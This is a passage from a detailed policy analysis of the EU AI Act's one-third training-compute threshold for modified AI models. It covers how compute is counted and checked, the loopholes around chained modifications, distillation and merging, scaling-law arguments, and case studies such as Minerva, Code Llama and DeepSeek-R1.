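| Reinforcement learning, 320,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | 2.0 × 10^19 | 0.003% |
| Full fine-tuning on 500 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.003% |
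| Continued pretraining on 1.5 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^22 | 10% |
| Continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | 33% |

### Step 3: what counts as training compute

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updates of the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission does not specify which definition applies to the numerator when someone modifies a model. The sensible reading is to use the same definition for the numerator and denominator, chosen by whether the original model has systemic risk.

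Most of the detailed rules concern cumulative compute. If the training data includes synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the modifier must count the compute used to generate it, including for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but must count the compute used to generate all 100. If the developer has merged models or started from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts too.

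The Commission leaves out several other costs:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- experiments that only teach the developers something, including failed attempts at making synthetic data
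- repeating parts of the forward pass to save memory

The last exclusion affects anyone who uses the hardware formula. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, so counting every operation the chips performed would give a total that is a third too high. The utilisation figure in the formula should therefore include only the operations that training requires.

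Excluding public data leaves a loophole. A modifier could publish a large synthetic dataset before training and no longer have to count the compute used to generate it. The Commission excludes public data because nobody may be able to tell which of it is synthetic. Erben and colleagues would go further and exclude all reusable synthetic data, since otherwise a company that makes its own data would have a higher figure than one that buys the same data. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute.

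It is harder to say whether rollouts count under the narrower definition. They don't update any parameters, but the updates depend on them. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that produces training inputs tailored to the current state of the model, which would include rollouts. Their most extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 10^11, so leaving out the search would understate the total more than 500-fold. The Commission has not adopted their test, but a modifier who includes rollouts is unlikely to get into trouble for it.

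The 30% margin also affects a ratio more than a single figure, because the errors compound if the numerator is 30% too low and the denominator 30% too high. If each estimate can be off by up to 30%, a declared ratio below about 0.18 means the true ratio is under one third, and a declared ratio above about 0.62 means it is over one third. Between those values, the estimates alone can't show which side of one third the true ratio is on. The range narrows if both estimates use the same method, because shared errors such as a wrong parameter count then cancel.

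### Checking a declared figure

A reviewer can start by calculating the figure with both formulas. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates. Across 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the estimates typically agreed to within a factor of two. A difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance.

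The study's main text combines the two estimates using their geometric mean, whereas its annex recommends the harmonic mean. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means are only about 1% apart, so a regulator's choice between them makes little difference.

One of the European Commission's examples shows why the comparison is worth making. Model H has 1 billion parameters, and the Commission estimates its training compute from chip-hours at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the other formula, that much compute corresponds to 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. The developer may have used that many, but it seems more likely that the chips ran well below the assumed 50% of their peak, or that the chip-hours included other work, such as running a teacher model. This matters a great deal to anyone modifying Model H. If the Commission's figure is right,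 they could fully fine-tune the model on 36 trillion tokens before reaching one third of its training compute.

The same comparison can reveal an understated numerator. Suppose a company declares that it continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens, a ratio of 0.1, but its invoices show 200,000 hours of H100 time. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The declared training needed only 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 10%, half the lowest normal value. At normal utilisation, the same chip time would give a ratio between 0.2 and 0.6.

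The explanation may be innocent. The company might have used the same chips for failed experiments or to serve customers, and generating text usually runs well below a chip's peak speed. But it might also have left some training out of its declared figure. The reviewer can ask for a log of tokens processed per second, which would show how efficiently the training ran, and a breakdown of chip-hours by job, which would show what else the chips were doing.

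This kind of check catches only large omissions. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a company that declares 0.25 when the true ratio is 0.4 could easily pass. The check also misses a company that falsifies both sets of records. Erben and colleagues suggest using energy consumption as an additional source, and investigating when a model performs unusually well for its declared compute. Neither energy data nor performance can replace the training logs when a ratio is close to the threshold.

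### Modifications in series

The European Commission does not say whether compute adds up when a company modifies a model in several rounds, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Five rounds at a ratio of 0.1 together use half the original model's compute, yet no single round exceeds one third. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, because the AI Act and the guidelines emphasise responsibility over a model's whole lifecycle and count training compute cumulatively. This seems right when one company makes all the modifications, since the Commission treats an original provider's successive training runs as parts of one model's development, and it would be odd if a modifier could avoid the rule by pausing between runs.

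The problem is harder when different companies carry out the rounds. Suppose three companies modify a model one after another, and each adds 30% to the total compute used on it so far. None of them exceeds one third, but together they add about 1.2 times the compute of the original model. The final model may have very little in common with the one the original provider documented, yet under the one-third rule none of the three companies has become a provider.

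The result also depends on which earlier model counts as the original. The second company in this chain uses 0.39 times the compute of the first model but 0.3 times the compute of the version it received, so it is a provider only if the first model is the baseline. The Commission refers only to "the original model". The version a company received is the better baseline for judging what that company did, since it is the model the company changed. But a regulator who wants to know how outdated the original documentation has become would need the total compute used since the first model.

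Ancestry can have a much larger effect when a developer builds a small model from a big one. Suppose a developer makes two models with 8 billion parameters each. The developer trains the first from scratch on 5 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model, which takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer makes the second by pruning a 70-billion-parameter model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, then training the pruned model on the same 5 trillion. The second model inherits weights, so the compute used to train them presumably counts, for a total of about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The two models may perform about equally well, but a modifier could train the second on 45 trillion tokens before reaching one third of its original compute, and could train the first on only 1.7 trillion.

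### Distillation and merging

Distillation gives a model abilities that were developed with someone else's compute. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and for a model without systemic risk the narrower definition probably also excludes the compute used to run the teacher. With a teacher of 400 billion parameters, generating a token takes about 17 times as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on it. A modifier that counts only the training would then leave out about 94% of the modification's compute. A modifier that uses the teacher through an API may not know the teacher's size, in which case it couldn't calculate the missing compute.

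In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) find that distillation and other ways of reusing a trained model can cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of up to about ten, and they recommend that regulators account for this when applying thresholds. They were writing about absolute thresholds, but correcting a ratio in the same way could raise it from 0.05 to as much as 0.5. The correction is rough because ten is an upper limit and the savings estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. A reviewer could use it to decide which distilled models to examine more closely, but it is too uncertain to decide who is a provider.

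They raise a similar concern about model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. P also no longer cancels when the model is expanded. If a company enlarges the example model from 8 to 12 billion parameters and then trains it on 1 trillion tokens, the token ratio is 0.067 but the compute ratio is 0.1.

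Merging has the opposite problem, because it can produce a very high ratio from almost no work. Suppose a hobbyist spends a few minutes averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the example model. The European Commission includes the compute that went into the merged weights. If the hobbyist treats one version as the original and adds the full training history of the other, the ratio is about 1 and the hobbyist becomes a provider. Erben and colleagues recommend counting any shared ancestor only once. The hobbyist would then add only the other version's fine-tuning, and the ratio would be 0.003% if that fine-tuning used 500 million tokens.

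Counting the shared ancestor once is clearly the better rule. The Commission does not state it, though a regulator could reach the same result by assessing the individual case. The rule still leaves some odd outcomes. Suppose two companies have each modified the example model at a ratio of 0.3 and a third company merges their models. The merger adds less than a third when measured from either company's model, but the merged model contains modifications totalling 0.6 when measured from their common ancestor. It isn't clear who would be responsible for them.

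### Records and who holds them

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep details of their chips, utilisation, training time and model architecture, along with the method and assumptions behind their estimate. A reviewer of a modification also needs to know exactly which model the modifier started from. The most useful addition would therefore be a checksum of the weights before and after each training run. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so a reviewer can use it to identify the starting model.

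| Point in dispute | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens trained on | Dataset token counts, number of passes over the data, logs of training steps and batch sizes |
| Work done by the chips | Chip-hours for each job, number format, tokens processed per second |
| Rollouts and discarded data | Answers generated per prompt, their average length, share kept for training |
| Modifications in series | Dated list of all training runs, with checksums before and after each |
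| Choice of ancestor | Documentation of each earlier model, with the checksum of the starting weights |
| Distillation | Source of each synthetic dataset, bills for using the teacher, date of any public release |
| Merging | List of the merged models, their shared ancestor, and the compute used on each since then |

Most of these records belong to the modifier. The original provider may want them too, because it may remain responsible for a model that others have modified below the threshold. The AI Act does not require modifiers to tell providers anything, so Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. This is harder for open-source models, since a provider that adds conditions could lose the AI Act's exemptions for free and open-source releases. In a long chain of modifications, there may be nobody with all the records.

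Cloud companies hold the best independent evidence. Their billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware and rates these records as usable now. Their main gap is that each company's records cover only its own customers, so they leave out training on privately owned chips and don't show when a customer has split a job between providers. Billing records also give only an upper limit on training compute, because they alone don't show what the chips were doing. Software can identify AI training from patterns of power and network use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

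Regulators would also have trouble getting the records. According to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the authorities access to cloud companies' data. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof. This could suit modifiers well, because a company that wants to show it stayed below one third could supply an invoice proving that it never rented enough chips to exceed that limit.

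Finding modifiers who have declared nothing is much harder. A company could use a third of the example model's compute by running 64 H100 chips at half their peak speed for about three months, a total of about 135,000 chip-hours. Monitoring schemes generally target far larger clusters. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Whistleblowers may be more useful, and EU whistleblower protections cover reports of AI Act breaches.

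For now, the EU, the US and the UK rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that none of them has an independent technical way to check these figures. Chips that securely meter their own operations could eventually provide one. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but these are meant for debugging, and a determined user could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop secure versions, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. A meter would show only how many operations a chip had performed, so the reviewer would still need the modifier's records to work out which operations belonged in the ratio.

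## Reasons for using compute as the measure

Training compute is difficult to calculate and check, but it has strong defenders. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for it in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. Heim later co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which repeats much of the argument. Both works defend thresholds for whole models, such as the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, and some of their reasons apply less well to modifications.

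### Practical advantages

Compute is a single number that doesn't depend on choosing a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. Heim and Koessler count three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone, and point out that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score a lot. Benchmarks also go out of date as models improve.

A modifier can calculate compute in advance. A company that plans to train the 8-billion-parameter example model on another 1.5 trillion tokens knows that the ratio will be about 0.1, and it can shorten the run before paying for any chips. It can't test the modified model before training it, and forecasts of test results are unreliable. Compute is somewhat harder to predict for reinforcement learning, because it depends on the length of the model's answers.

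Calculating compute also takes little effort. Tests for dangerous capabilities require experts and time, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability if the testers prompted it badly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model directly would ruin many startups, and that most of the models tested would pose no risk. This argument is even stronger for modifications, because far more people fine-tune models than pretrain them.

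Outsiders can in principle use a cloud company's records to check how much compute a developer used, without seeing the model or its data. For now, though, regulators rely on the figures that developers report.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. Using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model, whereas a developer can make a model score badly on a benchmark without reducing its abilities. This argument works well for pretraining, but someone modifying a model can get around the measure more easily, by switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

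### Why a ratio suits modifications

Compute tracks cost, so a threshold can be set where only well-funded companies will reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented chips, leaving out staff and experiments. At that price, the fixed threshold in the AI Office's April 2025 draft would have cost a little over $2,000 to cross. The one-third rule costs much more to cross, but how much more depends on the original model:

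| Training compute of the original model (FLOP) | Compute at a ratio of one third (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | $23,000 |
| 7.2 × 10^23 (the example model) | 2.4 × 10^23 | $170,000 |
| 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |
| 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $23 million |

A small company could afford the first of these, and the price is falling. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Small modifiers are protected mainly because ordinary fine-tuning usually takes only around 1% of the pretraining compute. The highest figure that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 was 14%, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%.

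A threshold set as a ratio also rises automatically as original models get bigger. This avoids a problem with fixed thresholds, which catch more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The same problem is behind a current dispute in Washington. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that a proposed safety threshold was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers.

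The ratio also becomes outdated as training methods improve, because a modifier may get more out of each FLOP than the original developer did. If today's methods are three times as efficient as those used for the original model, a modification at a ratio of one third achieves as much as the original training run. The ratio therefore understates the size of modifications to old models. Effective compute would correct for this by adjusting the FLOP count for the efficiency of the methods, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now because there is no agreed way to measure it.

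### Filtering models and settling obligations

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as an initial filter. They call it a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates only imperfectly with a model's accuracy at prediction, as does accuracy with capability and capability with risk. They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only cheap and reversible requirements, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and that any further requirements for the developer should depend on the test results.

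A filter can be useful even if it is inaccurate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that companies modify 1,000 models and that 20 of the results are dangerous in some new way. A filter selects 100 of the 1,000 for testing, including 19 of the dangerous ones. The only harm from wrongly selecting the other 81 is that they are tested unnecessarily. If the same threshold determined which companies had obligations, 81 companies would have permanent duties for no good reason. In both cases one dangerous model is missed, so a filter needs a low threshold to make such misses less likely.

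The one-third rule mostly determines obligations directly, since no later test can remove the duties on copyright and the content summary. It works more like a filter for choosing which models to test when the original model has systemic risk, because the modifier must then evaluate the modified model and can contest its classification. But one third is far too high a threshold for a filter, because almost no modified models would be tested if most fine-tuning uses around 1% of the original compute.

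A high threshold makes more sense for a rule that settles obligations, and Heim and Koessler say that stricter requirements call for more exclusive thresholds. But their main argument, that later tests will correct a crude measure's errors, gives the one-third rule little support. The rule is easier to defend as a way of allocating responsibility. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds in general as compromises between what matters and what can be measured.

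A proposal by Erben and colleagues also supports a threshold near one third. They suggest that developers need not track in detail any training techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's total compute, because such amounts are within the error of the estimates. A modification that uses one third as much compute as pretraining makes up a quarter of the combined total, just above that cut-off. The one-third threshold is thus close to the smallest modification that shows up clearly in an estimate of total compute. However, a modification too small to show up may still change the model a great deal. Erben and colleagues accept this, and would let regulators ask about smaller amounts when a technique raises concerns about risk.

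### What scaling laws predict at one third

The main scientific argument for compute thresholds comes from scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve with more training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a model with a lower loss gives the correct token a higher probability. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 13.5% (the geometric mean across tokens).

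They found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, provided that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

The exponent is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%.

A modification at a ratio of one third raises the total compute to 4/3 of the original, which is an increase of 0.125 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The predicted change in loss is

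(4/3)^(−0.05) ≈ 0.986

or a fall of about 1.4%. For the model with a loss of 2.0, the typical probability of the correct token would go from 13.5% to 13.9%. The compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that pace a third more compute is worth about two and a half months of progress in scale.

| Compute ratio | Total compute, relative to the original | Predicted fall in loss |
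|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| One third | 1.33 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 3.4% |
| 9 | 10 | 11% |

Later studies support the prediction. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds nearly the same exponent, about one twentieth, from a collection of published models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits two differently shaped curves to new training runs. Near the top of the range it tested, a third more compute lowers the loss by 1.3% on one curve and 1.1% on the other. However, the exponent varies between experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a scaling law is a local description of the data and should not be treated as a universal theorem.

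For most modifications, even 1.4% is probably too high. The law assumes that the model grows with compute, but someone modifying a model usually keeps its size and only adds data. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns in that case. The example model is already well into diminishing returns, with 1,875 training tokens per parameter. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute is to use about 20 tokens per parameter.

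A small fall in loss could still matter. Heim and Koessler note that abilities sometimes appear to jump while loss declines gradually, partly because people score tasks as either right or wrong. But the scaling laws give no reason to think a jump is likely at one third.

All of this applies when a modifier spends the extra compute as the original developer did, on the same mixture of text, which few modifiers would want to do. A company that trains a model on legal documents wants it to improve at law, and one that uses reinforcement learning has replaced next-token prediction with a different objective. These modifications can change a model much more than the formula predicts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pretraining, some of which involve no training, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Any such gain comes from the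 choice of data, objective or technique, which the compute ratio doesn't measure.

Heim and Koessler recommend leaving fine-tuning out of compute thresholds. They argue that scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, so there is no empirical basis for adding the compute used afterwards. They also consider the amounts too small to matter, and think it impractical to remeasure compute after every fine-tuning. The argument about small amounts is weaker now that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 use much more post-training, but the argument about scaling laws still applies. Scaling laws therefore can't justify the one-third rule. They predict little change when a modifier continues the original training, and they don't cover the most common modifications.

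### The general dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. She led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. Ansari quotes her judgement that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Cohere's summary for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), contrasts compute thresholds with the birth-weight thresholds doctors use, which work because low weight has a clear, well-documented link to harm. Cohere argues that compute has no such link, because better data, new architectures and later optimisation can all improve a model without a matching increase in compute.

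Cohere supports this with cases in which small models outperform large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, which weakens this evidence a little. Cohere also builds models, so it has an interest in where regulators set thresholds.

Hooker criticised thresholds for whole models, but the criticism applies even more strongly to a compute ratio for modifications. The optimisation techniques that Cohere lists include instruction fine-tuning, training on synthetic data from stronger models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The compute ratio measures these techniques directly, whereas in a threshold for whole models they add noise to a measure dominated by pretraining.

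Erben and colleagues responded to Hooker point by point in 2025. They answer the objection that small models can be dangerous by saying that the AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. They also argue that regulators should continuously review the threshold and can adjust it if better data lets models reach the same capability with less compute. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which doesn't require an exact relationship between compute and capability.

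These replies are reasonable for original models, but they support the one-third rule less well. The rule isn't used to rank modifications or find the largest ones, and modifications below the threshold are subject only to the Commission's case-by-case assessment, which has no defined test. Erben and colleagues also concede that compute predicts performance averaged over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task, and that the choice of technique may matter more for specialised abilities. This matters a lot for modifications, because most people who fine-tune a model want a specialised ability.

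By 2026 the two sides disagreed less. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) reviewed the literature and concluded that compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening but cannot work as a complete system of regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance on a broad set of benchmarks and uses pretraining compute as an example of how a proxy can fail.

Ansari is mainly concerned that none of the thresholds he reviews include computation at the time of use. This omission also affects the measurement of modifications. A short run of reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason at length before it answers, so that each answer takes more computation. The compute ratio includes the training run but none of the computation used to run the model afterwards.

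## How well the ratio tracks changes in capability

Scaling laws predict little change at a ratio of one third, but they describe models that get more of the same training. The evidence on other modifications comes from a handful of cases in which a developer published both the amount of extra training and the test scores before and after it. Only one study has tried to derive a threshold from data, and it used none of these cases in its calculation.

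### The 15% proposal

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Counting all of it would have been impractical, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of further training that reliably improves a model. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, either in one run or in several combined.

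The figure comes from the "Chinchilla" study, in which DeepMind trained many language models to find the best balance between model size and data. Pistillo and Villalobos put the standard deviation of the loss in that study at about 1%. To be 95% sure that a model has improved, they would need to see its loss fall by about 2%. They take loss to fall with compute at an exponent of 0.15, which gives

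0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute than the original training. They round this up to 15% to avoid false positives.

Pistillo and Villalobos say in their summary that fine-tuning improves performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the initial compute. This figure is a prediction from pretraining runs, not a measurement of fine-tuned models. The scaling exponent behind it, about 0.15, is also doubtful. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same 2% would take fine-tuning compute equal to 50% of the initial compute. The exponents differ partly because the Chinchilla formula has a floor that loss can never fall below, and an exponent near 0.15 fits only the loss above that floor. Pistillo and Villalobos seem to apply it to the whole loss, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. A corrected threshold would be well above 15%.

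A change that is just large enough to detect may also be unimportant. The 1% figure presumably reflects scatter between separately trained models. A modifier compares a model with its own earlier version, so they could detect much smaller differences.

Their own evidence includes large gains below the threshold. They chart three families of fine-tuned models whose test scores rose substantially, and say that fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute in every case. They also mention a method that can greatly improve performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the compute. They respond that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities, and that the threshold is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning. The threshold may be adequate for that purpose, but it indicates very little about how much a fine-tuned model has improved at any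 particular task.

### Continued pretraining in 2022 and 2023

Two of the best-documented modifications are old, and the models they produced are far worse than current ones. These modifications are still useful because each developer applied nearly the same method to models of several sizes.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes Minerva, which Google made by continuing to pretrain its PaLM models on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google had pretrained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens. The MATH benchmark consists of school competition problems, while the GSM8k benchmark contains simpler word problems.

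| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added tokens | 164 billion | 109 billion | 26 billion |
| Compute ratio | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| MATH score | 1.5% → 14.1% | 4.4% → 27.6% | 8.8% → 33.6% |
| GSM8k score | 4.1% → 16.2% | 33.0% → 52.4% | 56.5% → 58.8% |

The largest model had the lowest ratio and gained the most on MATH, about 25 points. On GSM8k it gained only about 2. So even for a single model and a single subject, the ratio gives no idea of the gain unless the test is specified. (The smaller two models are also above the 10% that Pistillo and Villalobos give as the maximum for their three families.)

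Lewkowycz and colleagues then had the largest model answer each MATH problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%, a gain two thirds as large as the one from fine-tuning. It required no further training, so its ratio is zero.

Minerva also shows that counting training steps can greatly overstate the size of a modification. The largest model was pretrained for 257,000 steps and then trained for 399,000 more on mathematical data, a ratio above 150%. But the later steps used far smaller batches, so the ratio in tokens is 3%.

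Meta used much more compute for Code Llama. It had pretrained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, and then trained three of them on another 500 billion tokens, mostly computer code, and the largest on a trillion (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023, *Code Llama*). HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python programming tasks.

| Parameters | Compute ratio | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
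| 7 billion | 25% | 12.2% → 33.5% | 20.8% → 41.4% |
| 13 billion | 25% | 20.1% → 36.0% | 27.6% → 47.0% |
| 34 billion | 25% | 22.6% → 48.8% | 33.8% → 55.0% |
| 70 billion | 50% | 30.5% → 53.0% | 45.4% → 62.4% |

If an outside company had done this training, only the 70-billion-parameter version would have made the company a provider under the one-third rule. Yet that version gained less than the 34-billion one on both tests, despite training on twice as much extra data. The comparison is imperfect because the larger model started from higher scores, and Meta also trained it, but not the smaller one, to fill gaps in the middle of a program. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Still, these results don't suggest any marked change in capability gains as the ratio rises from 25% to 50%.

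Much smaller amounts of further training raised some scores and lowered others. Training Code Llama on about 5 billion tokens of instructions used roughly 0.2% as much compute as all its earlier training. This training raised the 13-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 36.0% to 42.7% but lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's from 48.8% to 41.5%.

### DeepSeek-R1

More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, each starting from the base version of its V3 model. It trained R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. For R1, it also used some example answers.

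According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2,664,000 H800 GPU hours, and extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000. The GPU hours for the reasoning models come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Stage | H800 hours | Relative to the V3 base |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
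| Total | 147,000 | 5.3% |

The ratio for R1 depends on which compute the modifier counts. Excluding R1-Zero as an experiment gives 1.7%, and counting everything gives 5.3%.

Chip-hours also overstate the ratio in FLOP, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes that they achieve 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero there is enough detail to check this. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers, and trained on each answer once. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, an assumption, then generating them and training on them took

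8 × (37 × 10^9) × (5.3 × 10^10) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ratio is roughly 0.5%. If every answer had run to the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, the same formula would give about 2%. The formula leaves out the compute for attention, which is considerable in long answers, so the true figure is somewhat higher. But it is very unlikely to be near the 20% that Erben and colleagues estimated for R1's post-training, or that Epoch AI gave for R1-Zero relative to its base.

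With this small amount of compute, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a far larger gain than any in the older cases. The score also rose unevenly. Both it and answer length jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so some of the improvement came from changing a setting.

R1 has no exact "before", but the ordinary V3 assistant comes from the same base and makes a fair comparison:

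| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 68.0% | 63.7% |

Memorised answers probably don't explain the gains in mathematics. DeepSeek filtered test questions out of its training data, though it admits that the filter could have missed paraphrases. The Chinese olympiad took place after V3's training data cutoff, and the gain there is nearly as large.

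R1 improves most over V3 on the kinds of tasks where DeepSeek concentrated its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because tests of whole programs take a long time to run, and R1 is only slightly better than V3 at it. The same 5% ratio therefore accompanied a gain of 41 points on one test and a loss of 4 points on another.

AllenAI's Olmo 3.1 Think, a later open model with 32 billion parameters, provides a rough check. It scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, about the same as R1. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training the preceding version, Olmo 3 32B, took about nine days. AllenAI then continued the reinforcement learning for about three more weeks to make Olmo 3.1 Think. These times don't give a ratio, because the nine days include several runs of each stage with different settings, and the Commission excludes purely experimental runs from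 training compute.

### New ability or old ability brought out

Half a per cent of the compute may have improved the model's mathematics so much because the base model already had most of the ability but rarely used it. *DeepSeek-R1* leans towards this explanation, attributing "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" to the pretrained model. That model's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. On this account, the base model can already produce good solutions, and reinforcement learning makes them more likely. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies of the internals of fine-tuned models, which also found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms. This would also help explain why about a thousand good examples can sometimes improve a model's reasoning.

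One way to test the explanation is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If one of a hundred attempts is right, the model could in some sense already solve it. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 30.5% of HumanEval on a single attempt but 87.0% when allowed a hundred. After Meta's extra training, Code Llama solved 53.0% on one attempt and 96.2% with a hundred, so for the largest model most of the change was in reliability. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the hundred-attempt score went from 44.4% to 85.9%. That looks much more like new ability. (This was continued pretraining, but the same test works for reinforcement learning.)

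Epoch AI argues, by contrast, that enough reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however much inference compute they used. It also warns that there is little data on how such training scales. Both accounts could be right if light training mostly brings out existing abilities and heavy training adds new ones. The published evidence doesn't show how much training it takes to move from one to the other.

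The dispute matters because each account implies a different measure. If a modification only brings out an ability, that ability came from the original developer's pretraining, and the compute in the numerator has little to do with its size. A tiny ratio could then go with an enormous change in test scores, as with R1-Zero. Responsibility also depends on which account is right. Before release, an original provider can look for hidden abilities by testing with many attempts or doing some fine-tuning of its own, but it can't test for an ability the model doesn't have yet. If reinforcement learning creates abilities, the modifier is responsible for something new, and the compute used might be a reasonable measure of it.

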